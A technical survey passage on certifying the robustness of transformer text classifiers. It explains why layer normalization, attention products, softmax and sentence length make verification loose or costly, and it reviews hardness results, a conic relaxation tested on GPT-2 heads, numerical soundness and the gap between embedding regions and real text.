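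In a test on synthetic score boxes with 4 to 128 keys, exact optimization reduced the average gap between the certified margin and the best attack by 13% to 20% compared with the LSE bounds. Neither method certified any case with 32 or more keys. On a tiny example with one attention row, exact optimization improved the bound by 0.048 and left a gap of 0.205. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute 0.157 of that gap to bounding the values separately from the scores. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* likewise identifies the product of a varying query with the keys, rather than the softmax, as the main difficulty.

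## Which parts of the architecture make verification expensive?

Part of a network can make verification harder by loosening the bounds, which shrinks the certified radius, or by increasing the number of values the verifier must compute and store. Dividing by the standard deviation in layer normalization mainly loosens the bounds, while a long input sentence mainly adds computation.

| Part | Cause | Main cost | Evidence |
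|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization with division | Squares, a root and a reciprocal of varying numbers | Precision | $\ell_2$ radii about 25 to 100 times smaller (Shi and colleagues) |
| Products in attention | Both factors vary | Both | About 45% of running time (Feng and colleagues) |
| Softmax | Exponentials and a shared denominator | Both | Needs separate bounds for an exponential, a reciprocal and a product (Shi and colleagues) |
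| Sentence length | $n^2$ scores per head | Computation | 17 times the solving time for 2.6 times the keys (*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*) |
| GELU and tanh | Curved over almost every range | Precision | GELU and weight-value products cause most of the predicted looseness in GPT-2 blocks (*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*) |
| Residual addition, mean subtraction, pooling | Linear | Little | Exact in linear bounds and zonotopes |

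### Why layer normalization is hard to bound

Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a position's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$f(x)=w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d(x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon_s}.$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, multiplication by $w$ is elementwise, and $\epsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is linear and loses no precision. To bound the division, Shi and colleagues need linear bounds for the squares, the square root, the reciprocal, and the product of the reciprocal with $x-\mu$.

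The squares loosen the bounds most. If the range of $x_i-\mu$ includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is the constant 0. When this happens to many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation can be far too small, which makes the upper bound on its reciprocal far too large.

For example, suppose a vector of width 768 has half its coordinates at 1 and half at $-1$, so its standard deviation is 1, and suppose it can vary within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.01, less than 4% of its length. Any single coordinate can reach zero, so the lower bound on every square is 0. Only $\epsilon_s$ then keeps the computed standard deviation above zero, and with $\epsilon_s=10^{-5}$ the computed reciprocal can reach 316. The true standard deviation never falls below 0.96, because moving even one coordinate from 1 to 0 uses almost the entire radius.

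The upper bound on the variance has a similar problem. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le r$, let $P\delta$ be $\delta$ minus its mean. The variance then changes by a linear term plus $\|P\delta\|_2^2/d$. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so the second-order term is at most

$$\frac{r^2}{d}.$$

A verifier that bounds each coordinate separately gets a much larger number. One coordinate of $P\delta$ can reach $r\sqrt{(d-1)/d}$, so its square can reach $r^2(d-1)/d$. Adding up $d$ such squares and dividing by $d$ gives

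$$\frac{(d-1)\,r^2}{d}.$$

This is $d-1$ times the true maximum, or 767 times at width 768. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* uses this example to show how loose the bound can become when each operation is bounded separately, and proves that a better choice of slopes cannot remove the excess within a single layer of operations. Bounding the whole sum of squares at once avoids this excess.

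The size of the loss depends on the norm. In an $\ell_1$ ball, the factor is also 767, but in an $\ell_\infty$ ball it is only about 4, because the coordinates really can all change together. Shi and colleagues found the same order. On one-layer Yelp networks, the average certified radius is smaller with the standard form than without the division, by a factor of about 82 in $\ell_1$, 25 in $\ell_2$ and 9 in $\ell_\infty$.

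A zonotope analysis still gives the same sum if it squares each coordinate separately. If it instead treats the sum of squares as the dot product of the centered vector with itself, DeepT's dual-norm rule bounds the second-order term by about $55r^2/d$ at width 768. This is much tighter than $767r^2/d$ but still far above the true maximum.

### What removing the division changes

To avoid these losses, Shi and colleagues trained networks with the linear normalization $w(x-\mu)+b$ and compared them with networks that use the standard form. The table gives averages for $\ell_2$ perturbations of one word, with the standard form first in each pair.

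| Data and layers | Accuracy | Nearest word that changes the label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.7% / 91.5% | 15.384 / 1.005 | 0.019 / 0.483 |
| Yelp, 2 | 92.0% / 91.5% | 15.507 / 1.103 | 0.002 / 0.149 |
| SST, 1 | 83.0% / 83.2% | 15.630 / 0.658 | 0.013 / 0.454 |
| SST, 2 | 82.5% / 83.5% | 15.649 / 0.628 | 0.003 / 0.315 |

The radii alone understate the difference, because the nearest label-changing word is 14 to 25 times farther away in the standard networks, which include the division. On one-layer Yelp, the certified radius is 48% of the distance to that word without the division and 0.13% with it. On two-layer SST, the figures are about 50% and 0.02%. A search over words cannot prove that loose bounds account for the whole difference, but the bounds on the division are the most likely cause.

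Accuracy changes little. It falls by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points on Yelp and rises by 0.2 and 1.0 on SST. One point on SST is about 18 test sentences, so the rise is weak evidence that the simpler form is better. Networks with no normalization at all have similar accuracy and similar certified radii, which suggests that these shallow classifiers hardly need normalization.

Liu and colleagues build on the same code and also leave out the variance in their transformers, which have up to six layers. These networks reach 82.3 to 83.2% accuracy on SST and 91.2 to 91.4% on Yelp, so the simplification does not prevent training at that depth. These results do not show whether it would work as well in large pre-trained models.

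The simplified normalization also reduces computation in DeepT, because it is affine and so adds no noise symbols. With 32 words and width 256, the standard form would multiply 8,192 centered coordinates by a reciprocal, and each product would add a noise symbol. Squaring the coordinates separately would add another 8,192. A single normalization could therefore add 16,384 symbols, as many as all the ReLUs in a layer with a feed-forward width of 512, and each encoder layer has two normalizations.

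The modified network is a different classifier with its own trained weights, so its certificate does not apply to a network with the standard form. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* keeps the standard form when it certifies single attention heads of GPT-2, a pre-trained language model with 12 layers. It applies the perturbation after normalization, which allows it to study the original heads, but its certificates do not cover changes to the word embeddings.

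### Why the first attention layer is the easy one

When only one word varies, most attention scores in the first layer are fixed. A query from an unperturbed position is constant, and so are its scores with unperturbed keys. Its score with the perturbed key is linear in the perturbed word's embedding, because only one factor in each product varies. Only the perturbed word's score with itself multiplies a varying query by a varying key.

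The softmax then spreads the change to every position, because every row of attention weights includes the perturbed key. From the second layer on, all the queries, keys and values vary. For 32 words and width 256, the number of products with two varying factors is:

| Products | First layer, one perturbed word | First layer, two perturbed words | Every later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | 256 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
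| Weight times value | 8,192 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Total | 8,448 | 17,408 | 524,288 |

The second layer has 62 times as many products to approximate as the first. Verifying a one-layer network largely avoids the products between queries and keys, so results for one-layer networks are a poor guide to deeper ones.

Forward bounds also take more storage when more words are perturbed. Shi and colleagues argue that the number of perturbed words is usually small, because an imperceptible attack may change only a few words. If all $n$ words are perturbed, forward propagation loses its storage advantage over backward propagation.

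Checking every combination of perturbed words also adds computation. A 16-word sentence has 16 single positions to check, but 120 pairs and 12,870 sets of eight. Perturbing all the words together requires checking only one region, but that region is much harder to certify. If every word had equally large coefficients in the final linear bound, the certified radius for 16 words would be about a sixteenth of the radius for one, and the wider ranges would loosen the bounds and reduce it further.

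### Sentence length

Each attention head computes $n^2$ scores, and each softmax denominator has $n$ terms. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, each score is a sum of products over the head's coordinates, and each coordinate of the attention output is a sum of products over all $n$ positions. Doubling the sentence length doubles the number of ReLUs but quadruples the number of products in attention. A layer with width 256 and a feed-forward width of 512 has 32 such products per ReLU for a 32-word sentence and 128 per ReLU for a 128-word sentence.

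The growth is even faster in DeepT's softmax, which computes the exponential of every score difference. This takes $n^2(n-1)$ exponentials per head. With four heads, that is about 127,000 per layer for 32 words and just over a million for 64.

Methods that treat all the keys jointly can be more precise, but they slow down quickly as the number of keys grows. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* bounds a head by optimizing over a matrix that represents products among the token perturbations and attention weights. On GPT-2, the median solving time was 22 seconds for five keys, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen. Over this range, time grows roughly with the cube of the number of keys, and an ordinary review has far more than thirteen.

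A longer sentence does not have to loosen the bounds as much as it increases the computation. If every score width is at most $\Delta$, the same paper proves that the ranges of the attention weights in one row have a total length of at most

$$2\sinh\Delta=e^\Delta-e^{-\Delta}.$$

For $\Delta=0.2$, this is about 0.40 whether the row has ten keys or a thousand. With more keys, the attention weights are smaller, and their ranges shrink too. A verifier benefits from this only if its softmax bounds are tight.

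### Heads and head width

At a fixed network width, splitting attention into more heads does not change the number of products of query and key entries. Four heads of width 64 and eight heads of width 32 both need 256 products for each pair of positions. But the eight heads have twice as many scores, exponentials and softmax weights, so they need more memory.

More heads may also make each score easier to bound, because they are narrower, and the error in a score grows with the square root of the head width if the queries and keys keep the same ranges.

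Comparing the published networks does not isolate this effect. Shi and colleagues use four heads at width 256 and Liu and colleagues use eight at width 512, so the head width is 64 in both.

### ReLU, tanh and GELU

ReLU is easier to bound than smooth activation functions, which add error on almost every range. On $[1,3]$, for example, ReLU adds no error, but tanh does. Shi and colleagues bound tanh below by the line through its endpoints and above by its tangent at 2, and these lines are 0.13 apart at 1. If the range crosses zero, bounding tanh also requires a binary search to find each tangent point.

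GELU, the activation in GPT-2 and BERT, can add more approximations if the verifier handles each operation separately. Its common approximation is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)\approx\frac x2\left(1+\tanh\left(\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,(x+0.0447x^3)\right)\right).$$

This expression contains a cube, a tanh and a product whose two factors both depend on $x$. A verifier could bound it as a single function of $x$ to avoid treating those factors as independent.

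*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* estimates how much this matters on whole GPT-2 blocks. The test perturbs one token's vector at the input of a block by 0.05% to 0.2% of the vector's length and examines the part of the block's response that a linear approximation misses. The operations in GELU and the products of attention weights with values account for 79% to 92% of the predicted sum of separate errors. Layer normalization, the softmax and the query-key products account for the rest.

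This is consistent with the large losses from layer normalization in the 2020 experiments. At very small radii, the computed variance stays well away from zero, and even an excess factor of 767 multiplies a tiny number. At larger radii, the coordinates' ranges begin to include zero, and the reciprocal can become the main problem.

Most certified text classifiers do not use GELU. Liu and colleagues list ReLU as the activation for all their networks, including TinyBERT. Their TinyBERT reaches 80.9% accuracy on SST, lower than their networks without pre-training, so this setup may have lost some of the usual benefit of pre-training. It is unclear from this result whether the activation was responsible.

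### Residual connections and pooling

A residual connection adds no approximation error in linear bounds or zonotopes. It also lets a verifier analyze one head at a time, because the network adds the heads' outputs to the layer's input. But summing the heads' separate worst cases can give a loose bound, since different heads may reach their worst cases at different embeddings.

Pooling is also linear, whether it averages all positions or selects the classification token. Selecting one token can avoid much of the last layer's computation, because the verifier still needs every key and value but only one query. In the 32-word example, this reduces the number of products from 524,288 to 16,384. Average pooling needs the output at every position. Some classifiers add a tanh after pooling, but it acts on only one vector.

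### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

Some architectures replace the operations that are hardest to verify. Sparsemax turns scores into weights without exponentials:

$$p_j=\max(0,s_j-\tau),\qquad \sum_jp_j=1.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.4 and $-1$, it is 0.2, and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

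Sparsemax is linear in the scores as long as the set of keys with positive weights stays the same. A binary variable for each key can record whether its weight is positive, which suits mixed-integer programming. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues' *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2023) uses this approach to find exact worst cases for sparsemax attention.

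Exactness can require a lot of computation. For a 32-word sentence and four attention heads, each layer needs up to 4,096 such variables, and the search can grow exponentially with their number. Sparsemax also keeps the products of queries and keys and of attention weights and values. A network trained with softmax would need retraining with sparsemax, which might reduce its accuracy, because a certificate for the sparsemax version would not apply to the original.

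### Bounding the sensitivity of attention

Another approach bounds how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. If the classification margin has a known constant $L$ and equals $m$ at the original sentence, the prediction stays the same for every input less than $m/L$ away. Given $L$ and $m$, certifying each sentence takes one division instead of a pass through the network.

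Ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs are unbounded. Consider three one-dimensional tokens, $h$, $t$ and $-t$, with all learned matrices equal to 1. The output at the first position is

$$y(h)=\frac{h e^{h^2}+t e^{ht}-t e^{-ht}}{e^{h^2}+e^{ht}+e^{-ht}}.$$

At $h=0$, its slope is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. A small change to the query moves attention between two values that can be arbitrarily far apart, so no single $L$ works for every $t$. The softmax alone does not cause this. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves that the absolute changes in the softmax weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes.

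Standard layer normalization bounds the tokens, so the attention after it has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, when a token's coordinates are nearly equal, the slope of the normalization itself can reach 316 with $\epsilon_s=10^{-5}$ and a gain of 1. The resulting global constant may be too large to certify a useful radius.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) addresses this problem by basing scores on squared distances instead of dot products. In the three-token example, a score of $-(x_i-x_j)^2$ keeps the slope at $h=0$ below 1.65 for every $t$, because distant tokens receive almost no attention. The design requires queries and keys to share a learned matrix, which restricts the attention patterns a head can represent. Even with bounded attention, the Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so twelve layers with a constant of 2 each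 give an overall bound of 4,096.

A less restrictive option is to keep dot-product attention and penalize large sensitivity during training. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* derives an error constant for its certificate that depends on the size of the query-key matrix, the value map and the tokens. The constant is differentiable almost everywhere, so training could keep it small. The paper proposes this as future work and leaves open how much it would reduce accuracy.

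## Is the remaining looseness a fault of the methods or a limit of the problem?

A certified radius can fall short of the true safe radius because the verifier's bounds are poor, or because no fast verifier could do much better. For ReLU networks, researchers have computed how tight bounds of the usual kind can get. For attention, a recent preprint proves that some cases are hard for every fast method, but in its tests on a trained model, most of the looseness came from the verifiers.

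### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied verifiers that enclose each activation function separately in a convex region. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the smallest such region is a triangle:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

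CROWN keeps the triangle's upper line and one of its two lower lines. Zonotopes use a parallelogram that contains the triangle. The best possible method of this kind keeps all three inequalities for every neuron and solves a linear program for the smallest margin that satisfies them. Salman and colleagues prove that methods based on the dual of the verification problem cannot give a tighter bound than this linear program.

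Computing this limit for networks that classify digits and small photographs took more than 22 CPU-years. The resulting certified $\ell_\infty$ radii were only slightly larger than those from a fast existing method, while attacks succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times as large. The gap remained large when an exact solver replaced the attacks, so weak attacks do not explain it.

The barrier applies only to verifiers that treat each activation on its own. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by considering each activation together with the weighted sum that feeds it, still bounding one neuron at a time. Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. The triangle relaxation gives $y\le1+\frac12(x_1+x_2)$, which is 1 at $(1,-1)$, where $y$ is 0. Considering the inputs individually gives two bounds that are tighter together, $y\le1+x_1$ and $y\le1+x_2$, and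 the second is exact at that point. The triangle's bound is the average of these two.

The barrier also does not apply to semidefinite relaxations or branch and bound. This is consistent with GenBaB's results on vision transformers, where splitting ReLU ranges certified many more images than tuning the bounds did. But the barrier experiments used feed-forward ReLU networks, so they do not measure how much precision a verifier loses in the products and softmax of attention.

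### Which attention problems are hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* is a recent preprint by a single author, Masoud Ataei, and deals with single attention heads. The quantity to bound is one number computed from a head's output at one query position,

$$\varphi=\sum_j a_jh_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$ and $h_j$ is its value vector measured along a chosen direction. Each token varies independently within its own region, and the worst case $p^*$ is the largest $\varphi$ that results. How hard it is to compute depends on what varies:

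| What varies | Computing the worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores, independently, with fixed values | Exact, by sorting |
| Keys and values, with a fixed query | Exact in polynomial time |
| All tokens, each chosen from a list | Exact in polynomial time |
| A query and a key, each in a box | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range of about 1.12 to 2 | No polynomial-time method can guarantee an error below 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP |

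With a fixed query, each score depends on only one varying token. To test whether the output can reach a number $\theta$, multiply $\varphi\ge\theta$ by the softmax denominator and rearrange:

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\theta)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Each term now involves a single token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. If the total is negative, the output cannot reach $\theta$. Repeating the test for different $\theta$ narrows down the exact worst case and finds an input that attains it.

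For example, suppose one key is fixed with score 0 and value 0, and a second token moves along a line with position $t\in[-0.5,0.5]$, score $t/2$ and value $1-2t$. For $\theta=0.8$, the fixed key contributes $-0.8$. The second token's term is largest at $t=-0.5$, where it is $e^{-0.25}(2-0.8)\approx0.935$. The total there is positive, so the output can exceed 0.8. For $\theta=0.9$, the largest total is $-0.9+0.857=-0.043$, so the output stays below 0.9. The largest possible output is about 0.876, reached at $t=-0.5$.

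Lists are also manageable when the query varies. Ten words with eight candidates each have about 1.07 billion combinations. The verifier fixes the query to each of its eight candidates in turn, so it computes only $8\times72=576$ scores between the query and the other nine words. This works for one head, but after the first layer the tokens no longer vary independently.

### The reduction from maximum cut

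When a query and a key both vary, their score contains products of coordinates, which can encode the maximum cut problem. The task there is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Ataei uses a matrix by Alon and Naor for the encoding. A simplified version works as follows:

1. The key has a coordinate $y_i\in[-1,1]$ for each vertex, and the query has a coordinate $x_e\in[-1,1]$ for each edge.
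2. The head's weights make their score $s=\frac1T\sum_e x_e(y_i-y_j)$, where edge $e$ joins vertices $i$ and $j$, and $T$ is twice the number of edges.
3. The score is linear in each coordinate, so some corner of the boxes, with every coordinate at $1$ or $-1$, attains the maximum. The signs of the $y_i$ then divide the vertices into two groups. With the best choice of $x_e$, an edge between the groups adds 2 to the sum, and any other edge adds 0.
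4. The key has value 1. The query attends to itself with score 0 and value 0, so the output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which rises with the score.

In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the largest score is $4/6\approx0.67$ and the largest output is 0.661. In general, an algorithm that always decides whether the worst case reaches a given value would solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

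The bound on approximation comes from Håstad's theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the maximum cut to within a ratio better than 16/17. Ataei rescales the score so that its range has a length between 1.12 and 2, which turns this ratio into an error of 1/200 of the output's range.

That is only half a percent, and verifiers' bounds are often off by far more. The constant is not optimized, so the true limit may be higher. If the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption in complexity theory, is true, no efficient method can always estimate even the largest score of two tokens to within a factor of 1.67. These limits apply to the worst heads one can construct, and a trained head may be much easier.

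The hardness proofs also rely on box-shaped input regions, which correspond to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. For two tokens in $\ell_2$ balls centered at zero, with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary, so the problem may be easier for the $\ell_2$ regions that DeepT was designed to represent.

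### First-order and second-order accuracy

Since exact answers can be infeasible to compute, the preprint examines how fast a verifier's error shrinks as the perturbation radius $\rho$ decreases. The error is the gap $r-p^*$, where $r$ is the computed upper bound. A verifier is first-order accurate if this gap is at most proportional to $\rho$, and second-order accurate if it is at most proportional to $\rho^2$.

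The output moves by an amount roughly proportional to the radius $\rho$, so a first-order gap can remain a fixed share of that movement however small the region is. A second-order gap becomes negligible relative to the movement as the region shrinks. Halving the permitted error requires halving $\rho$ with a first-order method, but only dividing it by $\sqrt2$ with a second-order method.

In the example with one moving token, suppose the verifier bounds the attention weight and the value separately and then multiplies the bounds:

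| Range of $t$ | True maximum | Separate bound | Gap as a share of the output's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm0.5$ | 0.876 | 1.124 | 28% |
| $\pm0.1$ | 0.585 | 0.615 | 17% |
| $\pm0.01$ | 0.509 | 0.511 | 15% |

The bound combines the highest value with the highest attention weight, but these occur at opposite ends of the line, so no single input has both. A better softmax bound does not help, because another head could have the same ranges but let score and value vary independently, and its output would reach the bound computed from those separate ranges. Even the exact optimum over a box of scores is therefore only first-order accurate.

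### How the conic relaxation keeps scores and values together

To avoid that error, a verifier must record how the position a head attends to is related to the value it reads there. Ataei puts the token perturbations and the attention weights into one vector $\xi$, and introduces a matrix $Y$ to stand for all their products. The scores and the output are then linear in

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&\xi^\top\\ \xi&Y\end{pmatrix}.$$

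For a real input, $Y$ equals $\xi\xi^\top$. Requiring this would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that $X$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top Xv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. This still limits the error in the product of any two entries $a$ and $b$:

$$|Y_{ab}-\xi_a\xi_b|\ \le\ \sqrt{(Y_{aa}-\xi_a^2)(Y_{bb}-\xi_b^2)}.$$

Suppose $a$ is an attention weight that varies over an interval of length $W$, and $b$ is a coordinate of a perturbation of size at most $\rho$. Constraints on the squares keep the right-hand side below $W\rho/2$. Because $W$ is roughly proportional to $\rho$, the error is second-order in $\rho$. When Ataei replaced the constraint on the squared weights with a weaker one, the gap in tests shrank only as $\rho$ raised to a power between 1.10 and 1.35.

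The softmax needs one further approximation. The logarithm of a weight $a_j$ is $t_j=s_j-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. An exponential cone constraint enforces $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, and a straight line through the endpoints of the curve $e^{t_j}$ bounds $a_j$ from above. If $t_j$ ranges over an interval of length $w$, the line lies above the curve by at most $a_j^{\max}w^2/8$, where $a_j^{\max}$ is the upper bound on the weight, so this error is also second-order.

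The preprint proves that this relaxation is second-order accurate for tokens in balls, ellipsoids and boxes, and gives an example in which the gap shrinks no faster than $\rho^2$. In the example with one moving token, the relaxation finds the true maximum to within the solver's precision. No one has proved an order of accuracy for the transformer verifiers that use linear bounds or zonotopes.

### Why separate bounds on operations add up

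Linear bound propagation follows scores and values back to the same input, so it can avoid the error in that example. But it replaces each nonlinear operation separately, which causes a different loss. Let $\delta$ vary in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ in three dimensions, and let the network compute

$$\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\delta_3^2.$$

The true maximum is $r^2$. A verifier that bounds each square separately needs a line $a\delta_i+b$ that lies above $\delta_i^2$ at both ends of $[-r,r]$:

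$$ar+b\ge r^2,\qquad -ar+b\ge r^2.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $b\ge r^2$ for every slope $a$. At $\delta=0$, the three lines therefore add up to at least $3r^2$. The verifier uses the maximum of each square, although the squares cannot all be large at once. Tuning the slopes does not help because they have no effect at $\delta=0$.

Ataei proves this for general smooth functions and products. For a sum of squares $\frac12\delta^\top Q\delta$ over an $\ell_2$ ball, bounding the terms separately overestimates the maximum by a factor of at least the effective rank of $Q$, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. The factor of 767 for layer normalization is the simplest case.

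The result has several conditions:

- It concerns what remains of a function after subtracting its value and its linear approximation at the original input. An ordinary head output also has a linear part, so Ataei presents the link to whole heads as an interpretation.
- The input region must be symmetric around the original input, and each linear bound must hold for every combination of values in the separate ranges of an operation's inputs.
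- The sum of maxima also applies to several layers. But there the main part of the loss is independent of the slopes only if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the radius shrinks.

The preprint names CROWN, its tuned version α-CROWN, and DeepPoly, an abstract domain that works much like CROWN. The argument also applies to a single layer of zonotope rules for functions of one number, because each rule bounds the function between two parallel lines. DeepT's dot-product rule does not meet the argument's conditions, because it bounds the whole quadratic remainder at once. If DeepT treats the three squares as the dot product of $\delta$ with itself, its dual-norm rule gives $\sqrt3\,r^2\approx1.73r^2$ instead of $3r^2$. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly $r^2$.

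### Tests on the heads of GPT-2

The tests cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five plain sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token vector entering a head can vary within an $\ell_2$ ball whose radius is a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The perturbation is applied after layer normalization, and the goal is to bound the component of the head's output along the direction of its unperturbed output.

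The table gives the median gap, as a share of the output's range, for attention heads that attend to five tokens. Each row covers 720 cases. "Separate bounds" is the preprint's first-order method, which lets attention weights and values reach their worst levels independently.

| Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Separate bounds | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
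| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The conic relaxation was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The median ratio between CROWN's gap and the conic gap grew from 7.8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest, but with a fixed query it was about 4.5 at every radius. CROWN's gap shrank at least as fast as $\rho^2$ in these tests, so its disadvantage is a larger constant, not a lower order of accuracy. Running α-CROWN for 500 steps instead of 20 changed the median ratio by less than 0.1%, as expected from the argument about slopes.

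The source of the looseness is clearest when the query is fixed. Computing the exact worst case then takes a median of 0.13 seconds, so the problem is easy and all of the looseness comes from the methods. At a radius of 1%, CROWN's median gap was 11.3%, compared with 2.2% for the conic relaxation.

When the query varies, the reference is the best input that a local search found. The search probably comes close to the true worst case, because it found the exact answer in every fixed-query case with five tokens.

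The conic relaxation also becomes looser at larger radii. On small synthetic heads, all methods were loose when the upper and lower bounds on an attention weight differed by a factor between $e\approx2.7$ and $e^8\approx3{,}000$. This range covers 94% of the GPT-2 cases at a radius of 1%. With heads that read nine and thirteen tokens included, the median conic gap at that radius was 13.5%, and only 37% of cases had a gap of at most 10%.

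Much of this gap can also be avoided with more computation. Ataei split the score ranges of all 144 heads on one sentence at a radius of 1%, using up to 24 solver runs per head. The median distance between the bound and the best input found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. The best input did not improve, so the whole reduction came from tighter bounds.

For five tokens, one conic bound takes a median of 22 seconds, while CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. The matrix $X$ has 966 rows for five tokens and 2,510 for thirteen, and would have 6,177 for a 32-word sentence. Ataei proposes a version with many smaller matrices, whose total size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy this version loses.

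The preprint estimates how much tighter joint bounds could be across a GPT-2 block, using the remainder after a linear approximation. In 132 cases, the predicted sum of separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the true second-order maximum, with a median of 140. At the two smaller of the three radii tested, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times that predicted sum. Removing this excess would require a relaxation that couples the operations of a whole block, which Ataei leaves to future work. The preprint does not certify a whole network or compare the method with DeepT.

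### Errors in the computation itself

A tight bound is useless if numerical error makes it invalid. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, the upper bound the solver returned for the conic relaxation was invalid in 230 of 60,154 instances, because an actual input produced an output that exceeded it, by up to 0.00066. Solvers of this kind stop at an approximate solution, whose value can be slightly below the relaxation's true maximum.

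A safe dual bound corrects this. Suppose the task is to maximize $x$ subject to $3x\le1$ and $0\le x\le1$. The exact multiplier for the first constraint is $1/3$, which proves $x\le1/3$. If the solver returns 0.333 and the verifier takes this as the bound, it is too small. But for any multiplier $y\ge0$,

$$x=3xy+(1-3y)x\ \le\ y+\max(0,\,1-3y).$$

With $y=0.333$, this gives $0.333+0.001=0.334$, which is a valid bound. The inexact multiplier loosens the bound slightly but never makes it false. Ataei applies the same idea to the conic relaxation and adds an allowance for rounding. For GPT-2, the safe value was higher than the solver's by a median of 0.0000002. Ataei notes that the allowance is not a rigorous proof in interval arithmetic.

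Certifiers that use no solver still round their results. In single precision, $100{,}000{,}000+1$ rounds to $100{,}000{,}000$, so subtracting $100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0 instead of 1. To be sound in floating-point arithmetic, a certifier must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The sum then lies between $100{,}000{,}000$ and the next single-precision number, $100{,}000{,}008$, and the subtraction gives the range $[0,8]$, which contains the true answer. The network also rounds when it runs, and the order of its operations can differ between hardware, so a certificate for the deployed program must cover those errors too.

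Many published results do not meet this standard. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, for example, state that their proofs assume real arithmetic, while their reported certification results use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Rounding matters more when a certified radius is found by binary search, because the search ends where the computed margin is barely positive. Requiring the margin to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error would remove the risk.

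Mistakes in a certifier's mathematical rules can also make it unsound, as rounding can. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks these rules automatically. The developer writes the rules in a small language, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound represents neurons by symbols instead of numbers and uses a logic solver to determine whether any case violates the soundness condition, so one check can cover networks of any architecture. It doesn't check the code that implements the rules, so a programming mistake could still make a certificate invalid.

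## What does a region of embeddings say about real changes to a text?

Even if a verifier computed the true safe radius exactly, its certificate may not cover a given word replacement, because it applies to a region of embedding vectors. Replacing a word moves its embedding by a distance that training determines, and an $\ell_p$ ball covers the replacement only if the new vector lies inside it.

The ball can contain words that change the text's meaning, as well as vectors that belong to no word. Embeddings largely reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can be close together while a rarer synonym such as "sublime" is far from both. A ball around "good" that is large enough to include "sublime" might then also include "bad", for which a sentiment classifier should change its prediction. If the ball includes "bad", a sound verifier cannot certify it for a classifier that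 gets both words right.

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the true safe radius to measure robustness to replacing a word with a plausible alternative. A radius means little for this purpose unless it is compared with the distances between the embeddings of actual words.

### Measuring the embedding gap

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of embeddings and real sentences the embedding gap. They report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. To measure the problem, they automatically generate new variations of a sentence and check whether the verified regions contain them. They use "generalizability" for the regions' ability to contain such variations, and "verifiability" for the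 share of regions that a verifier can prove safe.

For balls, improving one measure worsens the other, because a larger ball covers more variations but is harder to prove safe.

Casadio and colleagues get better results by building regions from text. They take a sentence, produce variations by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, embed them all, and enclose the resulting points in a box. The tightest convex region around the points is their convex hull, but computing it explicitly is infeasible in many dimensions, so they rotate the box to fit the points more closely.

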